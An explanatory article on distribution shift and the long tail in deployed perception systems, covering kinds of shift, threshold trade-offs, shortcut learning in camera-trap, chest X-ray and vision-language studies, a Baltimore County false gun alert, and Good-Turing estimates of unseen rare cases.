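# Distribution Shift and the Long Tail in Deployed Perception Systems

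## What a learned perception system assumes about the world

A learned perception system turns sensor readings into reports about what is present, such as "pedestrian ahead", "leopard" or "possible nodule in the left lung". The sensor may be a camera, a medical scanner or a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The system produces its reports with a model, a mathematical function that often has many millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers build the model from labeled examples rather than from a written description of what a pedestrian looks like. People collect images and label each one with the correct answer, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels.

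Those examples come from particular places, devices and months, but the finished model is used in other places, on other devices and in later years. This mismatch is called distribution shift. In the first book on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey opens his chapter with a camera company that has built recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other makes. Whether the software will work well on those cameras depends on the assumptions built into it.

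### From image to report

A camera on a car delivers each frame as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each class it was trained to recognize, such as 0.83 for "pedestrian" and 0.11 for "cyclist" in some region of the frame. The scores look like probabilities but aren't guaranteed to behave like them. The system compares each score with a threshold that engineers fixed beforehand. In this example, it reports a pedestrian if the threshold is 0.5 and nothing if it is 0.9.

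*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Perception is the second stage, and the planning software in the third works from its output. In the simplest design, a pedestrian whose score falls below the threshold has no effect on the decision to brake.

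Such a system can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (or false positive) is a report of something absent, and a miss (or false negative) is a failure to report something present. Suppose engineers run a pedestrian detector on 10,000 labelled frames, 200 of which contain a pedestrian:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 180 | 98 (false alarms) | 278 |
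| Detector reports nothing | 20 (misses) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of pedestrians the detector reports, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty frames that trigger a report, 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, 180 of 278, or about 65%. More than a third of the reports are wrong despite the 1% false-alarm rate, because empty frames outnumber frames with pedestrians 49 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when most frames are empty. This detector gets 98.8% of frames right, but one that never reported anything would get 98%.

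Lowering the threshold would recover some of the 20 misses and add to the 98 false alarms. Raising it would do the reverse. Where to set it depends on how harmful the designer judges misses and false alarms to be, and that judgement will differ between emergency braking and a wildlife survey.

### What a good test score guarantees

Training uses a fixed labelled sample. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the sample small. The developer wants a small average loss over everything the system will meet, but nobody can compute that. A model with enough parameters can come close to memorising its training images, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

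Developers therefore hold some of the sample back. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, for example, used 70% of the data from each period for training and kept 30% for testing. If the held-out images are independent draws from the same source, and nobody has used them to tune the model, their error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate on further draws from that source. For the detector above, with 118 errors in 10,000 frames, the estimate of 1.2% carries a margin of roughly 0.2 percentage points either way. This is a real guarantee, and it requires no understanding of how the model works inside. (Consecutive video frames are near-duplicates, so a test set made of them is worth much less than its size suggests.)

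The guarantee covers only that source. Hodge and colleagues call the belief that training, testing and operation all draw on one distribution the "closed-world assumption". A distribution here is the set of relative frequencies with which inputs and their correct labels occur in some setting. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that a roadside detector trained partly on images from a game engine did very well on test images from the same engine but disastrously in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the model had learned the texture. The held-out images had that texture too, so testing on them could not expose the problem.

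Holzinger and Colletti measured a slower version of the same failure. They trained models to classify the sitter's sex in a dataset of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. Hair, clothes and accessories change over the century, while the pose hardly does. The models were trained on portraits from all years up to a given period, then tested on held-out portraits from those years and on portraits from later years. Accuracy declined as the gap between training and test years widened, which a test on held-out portraits from the training years alone would have missed.

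The guarantee also applies only to average performance. If one frame in a thousand shows a wheelchair user after dark, a model that misses every one of them loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The long tail is the very large number of such rare kinds of case, which together make up a notable share of what a system encounters. For statistical reasons, collecting more data reduces the number of unfamiliar cases but does not eliminate them.

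Inputs that are rare in the training data differ from inputs the system was never meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, the set of places and conditions in which the system is permitted to work, while a rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may still fail to learn it from a handful of training images. Inputs like the training data are usually called in-distribution, and inputs unlike it are called out-of-distribution. Both terms are relative to a particular training set, so an image that is ordinary on the road can be out-of-distribution for the model.

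### Three ways for a distribution to change

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for its correct label. The distribution p(x, y) gives the relative frequency of each pairing of the two. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images turn up, and p(y | x) gives the correct label for a given image, or the odds of each label if the image is ambiguous. On the other side, p(y) describes how common each class is, and p(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. The long-run error of a model f is an average over this distribution:

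R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

where L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If p changes, R can change, even though every parameter of f has stayed put. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, accordingly define shift as any difference between the training and test versions of p(x, y). The three standard kinds differ in which factor moves.

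In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a car's perception model trained on daytime frames is used at night, the images are darker, but the same objects still count as pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, and more fog than the designers anticipated.

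In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. For example, if a herd of deer moves into the valley below a wildlife camera, deer might go from a tenth of the pictures to half, but they look the same as before. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) measured how the species mix changed at individual cameras and found large changes at some and slight changes at others.

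In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same image gets a different correct label. For example, a camera on a building site might flag workers without a hard hat. If the site then starts to require a reflective vest as well, the correct label for an image of a worker with a hat but no vest changes from "compliant" to "violation".

The distinctions matter because each kind of shift leaves something fixed that engineers can use. Under label shift, pedestrians look the same as before, so the detector in the table keeps its 90% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate. If a fraction π of frames contain pedestrians, it will report one in a fraction 0.90π + 0.01(1 − π) of all frames. If it starts reporting pedestrians in 5% of frames, π must be about 4.5%, up from 2%, and engineers can calculate this without labelling any new images. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the same calculation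 for any number of classes. Concept shift allows no such calculation, because the images at the building site look exactly as they did and only new labels can reveal the change.

Even the milder assumptions guarantee less than they seem to. Shai Ben-David, in a closing comment to the 2009 volume, calls the covariate-shift assumption practically vacuous on its own. Suppose every training image has the label 1 and every later image has the label 0. A single unchanging rule could have produced both sets if the training images all fell on one side of its decision boundary and the later ones on the other, but no method could have learned that rule from the training set. Learning also requires an assumption that limits the possible rules, such as that similar images tend to have the same label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly points out that the usual measure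 of concept shift is ill-defined where inputs in use fall outside the range of the training inputs, because the training distribution has no p(y | x) for an image it never produces.

A class absent from the training data is a harder case than any of these. It resembles label shift, with p(y) rising from zero, and Hodge and colleagues classify it that way. But label shift usually assumes that the model has already learned what each class looks like, and here it has had no examples of the new class to learn from. An ordinary classifier can score only the classes it was trained on, so one trained on deer, foxes and badgers will label its first wild boar as one of those three, or score it below every threshold and not report it. The π calculation also fails, because it assumes that the new images contain only known classes.

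### Where the terms come from

Statisticians studied biased samples long before anyone trained a detector, and James Heckman proposed a correction for one form of the problem in 1974. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper dealt with settings such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population of interest. Shimodaira weighted each training example by the ratio p_use(x) / p_train(x). If night frames make up 10% of the training set and 50% of actual driving, each night frame gets a weight of 5 and each day frame a weight of about 0.56.

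The paper also showed that ordinary unweighted training is the better choice when data is plentiful and the model is flexible enough to express the true relation between input and label. Arthur Gretton reports in the 2009 volume that weighted and unweighted training differed fairly little with a lot of data and careful validation. So covariate shift need not do harm, provided the training set has some examples of the new conditions. If it has no night frames at all, the ratio is infinite and there are no examples to weight.

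The volume grew out of a 2006 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit it with the first use of "dataset shift", a term now used interchangeably with "distribution shift", and note that it did not cover concept shift. They found half a dozen other names for the general problem and contradictory definitions of covariate shift.

Researchers still do not fully agree on these terms. Storkey classes a camera's move from good light to bad as "domain shift", while Hodge and colleagues treat the change from day to night as covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud. A pedestrian causes the pixels, so on a literal reading of their definitions nightfall would be concept shift. The disagreement is harmless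 for most images, because the picture alone determines the label and p(y | x) stays the same at night whichever way the causation runs. But when an image is ambiguous, such as a grey smudge at dusk that could be a deer or a dog, the best guess depends on how common each animal is, so label shift also changes p(y | x).

### Changes that arrive together

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them rarer and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. Later work disputes the first reason. Holzinger and Colletti write that the kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation, and *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* found severe class imbalance and change over time entangled in practice. There has been some progress on the second. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a form of shift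 that arises when label shift and covariate shift follow one another, which covers more real cases than either assumption alone.

Drift is shift that happens over time at one deployment. *distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, treats the source of a change (time, environment or subgroup) as mostly separate from which factor of p(x, y) changed. A single season at a wildlife camera shows why, because time alone can change several things at once. Snow and shorter days change the images. Migration changes the class mix. The hares turn white, so p(x | y) changes for that class and not for the others. A raccoon dog also appears, a species that no one had in mind when labelling the training set.

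## How changed conditions turn into false alarms and misses

Label shift is the easiest change to trace because only the class proportions change, and the model processes each image exactly as before. For example, a hypothetical detector reports 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the inputs that contain none. If one input in 100 contains a target, a million inputs produce 9,500 correct reports and 9,900 false alarms, so precision, the share of reports that are correct, is about 49%. If targets become a hundred times rarer, the same number of inputs produces 95 correct reports and 9,999 false alarms, and precision falls to about 0.9%.

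With s for sensitivity, a for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of inputs that contain a target:

precision = sπ / (sπ + a(1 − π))

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the correct reports almost disappear. The staff who respond therefore get about half as many reports as before and almost never find anything. To bring precision back to 49%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

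Targets this rare are normal in security work. Baltimore's city schools use Evolv walk-through scanners at 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% of them, or some 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly always because of laptops, cans and drink containers. School officials reported that the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year. They credit deterrence, but the figures don't show whether any weapon got through. Even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 140 students a day at these schools.

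### Scores that move while the threshold stays put

Covariate shift can change the scores themselves. Suppose the invented detector's scores follow two bell curves (normal distributions), each with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs without a target have an average score of 0, inputs with one have an average of 3.97, and the threshold is 2.33. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then:

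misses = Φ(2.33 − 3.97) = Φ(−1.64) ≈ 5%

false alarms = 1 − Φ(2.33) ≈ 1%

If fog lowers the contrast of real targets enough to reduce their scores by 1.5, their average drops to 2.47, barely above the threshold, and misses rise to Φ(−0.14), about 44%. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, so an engineer who watches only for false alarms will not notice the added misses. If glare instead adds 0.5 to the scores of empty scenes, false alarms rise to 1 − Φ(1.83), about 3.4%, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

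The obvious response is to move the threshold:

| Condition | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.33 | 5% | 1% |
| Fog | 2.33 | 44% | 1% |
| Fog, threshold lowered | 0.83 | 5% | 20% |
| Glare | 2.33 | 5% | 3.4% |
| Glare, threshold raised | 2.83 | 13% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold makes the system flag every input that scores between the new value and the old one, whether or not it contains a target, so it can only reduce misses and increase false alarms. Fog has reduced the distance between the curves from 3.97 to 2.47, and changing the threshold does not affect that distance. A common measure of this separation is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random input with a target scores higher than a random input without one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and fog lowers it here from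 about 0.998 to 0.960.

Moving the threshold would fully correct for fog only if fog lowered every score by the same amount, whether or not a target was present. If that amount were 1.5, the distance between target and non-target scores would stay the same, and a threshold of 0.83 would restore both original error rates.

The same trade-off between false alarms and misses applies when targets become rare. If only one input in 10,000 contains a target, the clear-weather detector needs a threshold of about 3.87 for half its reports to be correct, and at that threshold it misses 46% of targets.

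### Cues that hold only in the sample

How far the scores move depends on which features the model uses. Training lowers the average loss on a sample, so the model comes to rely on any feature that helps predict the label in that sample, whether it belongs to the object, the background or the equipment.

A classifier for sheep and goats might be trained on equal numbers of each. In the sample, body shape indicates the right animal in 90% of images, and the background does so in 95%, because people mostly photographed sheep on pasture and goats on rock. If the two cues err independently, only the background is right in 9.5% of images and only the shape is right in 4.5%, so the best rule for this sample is to follow the background. That rule scores 95% on held-out images. On a farm where both animals graze on pasture, it calls every animal a sheep and scores 50%. Shape alone would have scored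 90% on both the held-out images and the farm.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this kind of loss with wildlife cameras, which stay fixed on one spot and so record every animal against the same background. They used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a model on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images taken by those cameras on alternate days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. Alternating the days kept seasonal change out of the comparison.

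Classification error on whole images was 19% at the familiar cameras and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal removed most of the background and cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at new cameras was still more than double. Background therefore explains only part of the gap, and lighting, camera type and the animal's pose probably explain some of the rest. Label shift is an unlikely explanation because the species mix was similar in the two test sets. Training on all the images from the same ten cameras, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy on crops at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

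Detecting animals transferred to new sites much better than identifying their species. On single frames, the detectors' mean average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds, with 100 as perfect) fell from about 77 to about 71. When Beery and colleagues used the most confident frame from each burst, it fell by less than one point. This makes it less likely that animals at the nine new sites were simply harder to see. The networks date from 2018, but the images are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the African savanna to study changes of region.

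### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In medical imaging the misleading cue can be the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured the AUC of each:

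| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues contrast these two scores, but their table shows that the model did no better within NIH or Mount Sinai alone than in Indiana. Much of the pooled score came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled set, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both.

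Zech and colleagues tested whether models exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model performed consistently in Indiana. When they differed tenfold, it did better on new images from the two training hospitals but worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut causes harm, because nothing else about the sampling changed.

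The size of the harm is less certain. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Two of the three institutions' label sets were produced automatically and one manually, so some of the apparent loss between hospitals may reflect disagreement about what counts as pneumonia.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the sheep and goat example, relying on the background improved the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, and cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many different models fit the sample equally well. If shape and background both indicated the right animal in every training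 image, the images would not show which cue to trust, and chance details of training would determine which one the model used.

To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the usual test images the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the corrupted images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary images of the same classes.

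They found the same pattern in a model for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, again differing only in random initialisation, varied more in AUC on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between scores and actual disease rates) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera set held only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the difference in spread.

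Underspecification explains the spread between copies, but not the whole loss. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, many times the difference between the best and worst seeds. Developers can still use the spread by training several versions and choosing among them with tests that imitate the conditions of use. They cannot make this choice from the ordinary test score.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

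Vision-language models answer written questions about images and learn from far broader data than a camera survey or a hospital archive. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in these models by examining mistakes. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions, then used the model and later human reviewers to pick out which of its 11,225 errors a misleading cue might explain. For instance, a model can answer "rainy" when an image shows an open umbrella in sunshine. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models lost 30 percentage points or more of accuracy when the cue was present.

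On the 124 original questions, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. The scores were low partly because the benchmark included only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. On the generated images with the misleading cue, scores ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The 124 questions were about 0.2% of the initial pool, so the benchmark shows that broadly trained models can have such shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts are common. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

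Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images of some shortcuts raised its accuracy from 35% to 78% on original questions about other shortcuts, but lowered it from 81% to 67% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models owe some of their ordinary accuracy to shortcuts. The artificial style of the training images may also have contributed to the drop, since fine-tuning the same model on the much smaller set of original photographs raised its shortcut score to 46% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions.

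When engineers know the misleading cue, they can group the training data by it and train the model to minimise error on the group where it does worst, such as goats on pasture. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach is limited when the list of groups is incomplete. Any population of two or more groups contains at least one group for which the following holds. If that group is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or the approach permits a solution that treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. The paper's own method needs no list, because it corrects the model along the directions in which its low-confidence errors cluster. Without group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, but it still needs the neglected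 group to appear somewhere in the data.

### What theory can guarantee

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting. Let H be a class of possible models, such as all networks of one design, for a problem with two labels. For every model f in H:

R_use(f) ≤ R_train(f) + D + λ

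R_train(f) is the model's error rate on the training distribution, which can be estimated with a held-out test. D measures how much inputs in use differ from training inputs. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on inputs in use. Estimating D requires images from both settings but no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the training distribution and in use that any single model in H can achieve.

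To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves λ. Wherever f is wrong in use, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_use(f) is at most R_use(g) plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most D. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong there, so their rate of disagreement on training inputs is at most R_train(f) + R_train(g). Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 1%, a D of 5% and a λ of 2%, the error in use is at most 8%.

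Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, because λ includes an error rate in that setting. In the earlier example, a building site begins to require reflective vests. If 30% of its images show a worker with a hat and no vest, and the images look the same as before, then D is zero. But any single model must get each of those images wrong under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is at least 30%.

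The bound describes the worst case, so a large D does not predict failure. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly. If H also contains pairs of models that agree on one hospital's images and disagree on the other's, D is close to 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The actual drops in performance between hospitals were far smaller.

It does suggest reducing D by training the model on internal features that look alike in both settings. Beery and colleagues tried a version of this across camera sites and saw no improvement. This may be because removing the features that distinguish sites can also remove those that distinguish species, which raises λ.

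Importance weighting, the correction that Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift, avoids D by rewriting the error in use as an average over training inputs:

R_use(f) = ∫ [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · L(x) · p_train(x) dx

where L(x) is the expected loss of f on input x. The p_train terms cancel, but only where p_train(x) is above zero. If a tenth of the images in use show snow and no training image does, the weighted average covers the other nine tenths and omits the snow. The error on snow could be anything from 0% to 100%, which leaves the total uncertain by ten percentage points.

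Having very few examples of a condition is nearly as bad as having none. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training frames show fog, but half the frames in deployment do. Reweighting the training frames to match gives each foggy frame a weight of 500 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 40, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as one from 40 unweighted frames. Underspecification is a version of the same gap. If the sample contains no goats on pasture, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

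### A false alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They searched him and found a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search images from several thousand existing security cameras for guns.

The software had reported a possible firearm. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the students who later sued put its confidence at 90%. Accounts differ on the cause. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it were responsible, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The following month, The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's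 Inspector General for Education had attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and had concluded that the bag itself did not set it off.

People then had several chances to stop the error. Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and forwarded it. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety officials cancelled it between 7:05 and 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The principal told investigators that she had not noticed the cancellation until afterwards. The students allege in their lawsuit, filed in November 2026, that she overrode it, but no court has ruled on that claim.

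The perception error was a false alarm, but the software's alert was not the only cause of the police response. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same product, alerts go only to the security team, and its director told the Banner in 2025 that the district had had no false positives.

Distribution shift could plausibly have caused this false alarm, but nobody has shown that it did. The alert came after sunset, and an unusual grip in poor light may well have been rare in the training images. But the rarity of guns in schools and a low alert threshold are enough to explain a false alarm without any shift. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that staff had found three guns in the county's schools by mid-November that year. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert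 told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for human review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

The students' lawyer claims 12 false positives a day across the county. Spread over 7,000 to 9,500 cameras, that would be only about one per camera every two years, but still thousands of alerts in total. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of alerts had required a call to the police. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit alleges that more than 99% were false positives. The two claims differ because a toy gun might justify an alert without requiring police.

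An investigator would need the false-alarm rate broken down by hour and lighting, or a comparison of the evening's images with the training set, to establish that distribution shift had occurred. The district's statement and the press accounts of the inspector general's report contain neither.

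## Why rare cases remain after large amounts of data

When a perception system fails on an unfamiliar case, engineers can collect examples of that case and retrain the system. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of case cause the remaining failures. A few rounds of retraining may be enough if a dozen kinds cause most of the failures, but they barely change the failure rate if a hundred thousand kinds each cause a handful. Engineers can find some evidence of which situation they face in the data they have already collected.

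### Estimating what has not turned up yet

Suppose a team logs 10,000 objects that its cars met on the road and sorts them into kinds, such as traffic cone, mattress and loose dog. It finds 140 kinds, 70 of which appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next object will be of a kind not yet in the log by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of objects logged. Here that is 70 / 10,000, or 0.7%. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Geneticists now use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

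To see why the estimate works, imagine a log with one extra case, 10,001 in all, in random order. The last case is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs only once in the whole log. Every case is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by 10,001. If kind j has probability p_j, then after n cases:

expected unseen share = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n = (expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 cases) / (n + 1)

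The estimate uses the actual count instead of the expected one. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, derive confidence intervals for it.

The argument requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. If a camera films the same mattress in ten consecutive frames and the team counts each frame, one encounter is recorded as ten, and the estimate comes out too low. Drift can also introduce kinds that the old log could not have contained.

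The estimate can also be imprecise. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), it has a small relative error when frequencies follow a power law but not when they follow a geometric distribution, in which each kind is, say, half as common as the one before. In that case, only one or two kinds on average appear exactly once, however long the log grows, so the estimate fluctuates widely. The paper's main result is that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution.

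### How slowly the unseen share shrinks

Rank the kinds from commonest to rarest, and let the k-th have probability p_k = C·k^(−s), where s is greater than 1 and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small s means a heavy tail. After n cases, kind k has turned up about nC·k^(−s) times on average. That number falls below 1 at about rank K = (Cn)^(1/s), so the log contains most kinds before K and few after it. Adding up the probabilities beyond K gives the unseen share, apart from a constant factor:

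unseen share ≈ Σ_{k>K} C·k^(−s) ≈ C·K^(1−s) / (s − 1), which is proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/s))

With s = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 100 times the data. With s = 1.25 it is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times the data. The exact formulas that Ben-Hamou and colleagues give also supply the constants:

| s | Unseen share after 1 million cases | Extra data for a tenfold cut | Share of observed kinds seen only once |
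|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004% | 32 times | 33% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 100 times | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 1,000 times | 67% |
| 1.25 | 7% | 100,000 times | 80% |

The last column can be used to measure s. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of all kinds seen, approaches 1/s as the log grows. In the invented log this ratio is 70 / 140, so s is about 2. Engineers have to measure s this way rather than assume it, because the amount of data needed for further progress depends heavily on it. A power law also implies that there are infinitely many kinds. If the real list is finite, the unseen share eventually falls much faster than the table suggests.

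A model may need more than one example to learn a kind of case. If it needs m examples, then after n cases it covers roughly as much as it would after n/m cases if one example were enough. For m = 100, the share of cases from kinds with too few examples is about 10 times the unseen share when s is 2, and about 2.5 times when s is 1.25.

This depends on what counts as a kind, which is partly a human choice. A team that treats all animals on the road as one kind will soon have an example of it, but if the team separates them by species, pose and lighting, nearly every sighting will be new. The most useful grouping would put two cases together when a system that handles one will also handle the other, but defining it requires knowing how the model generalises. The unseen share is therefore not an error rate, since a model may handle an unseen kind correctly and fail on one that appears often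 in its data.

### Rare events in driving logs

The driverless-car company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of its own driving logs for unusual situations (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Automated mining kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 searched.

The mining combined hand-written rules with vision-language models. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, which covered detected and tracked objects, their predicted movements, and the map. A rule could search for a cyclist losing control nearby, a uniformed person directing traffic, a flooded road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. There were 11 categories, including construction, pedestrians, cut-ins by other vehicles, debris and special vehicles. For the "Spotlight" category, the team used Google's Gemini model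 to search for particular rare objects.

The 0.03% is the frequency of situations that met Waymo's criteria, some of which cover familiar events such as merging on a freeway or meeting a group of cyclists. That is presumably why reviewers rejected 70% of what the mining returned. The mining could also have missed cases, because a rule based on detections would not find an object that the labelling software failed to detect, and the reviewers saw only what the mining had kept. The figure is reasonable evidence that difficult situations make up a small part of ordinary driving, but it doesn't measure how many different kinds there are.

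Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If rare cases made up only 0.03% of those miles, they would still account for about 900 million miles.

Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, avoided the problem of automated selection by having people inspect every image. They combined 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets and had annotators mark 90 rare classes. The work took eight months. Annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total.

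The team chose classes based on their effect on driving, how dangerous they are, and rules that protect vulnerable road users. The list includes wheelchairs, firefighters, loose animals, temporarily invalidated road signs and fog. A class counts as rare if it appears in few frames of driving data, so dogs count even though they are common in daily life. The list also separates real cows from statues of cows, a distinction that matters for driving and that a coarser list would lose.

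The 344,966 training and validation images in *SearchAD* come from 11 datasets and cover 90 classes. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images, at most about 0.07% of the total, and some appear in fewer than 50, or less than about one image in 7,000. Only one of the source datasets had examples of all 90 classes in these images, and KITTI, long a standard dataset in the field, had 47. Datasets that select unusual scenes in advance make rare classes look more common than they are. For example, class frequencies in CODA, a collection of road corner cases, are often about ten times those in *SearchAD*.

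These counts cannot give s either, because people chose the classes beforehand. A Good-Turing estimate needs a record of everything that appeared, including things nobody had listed.

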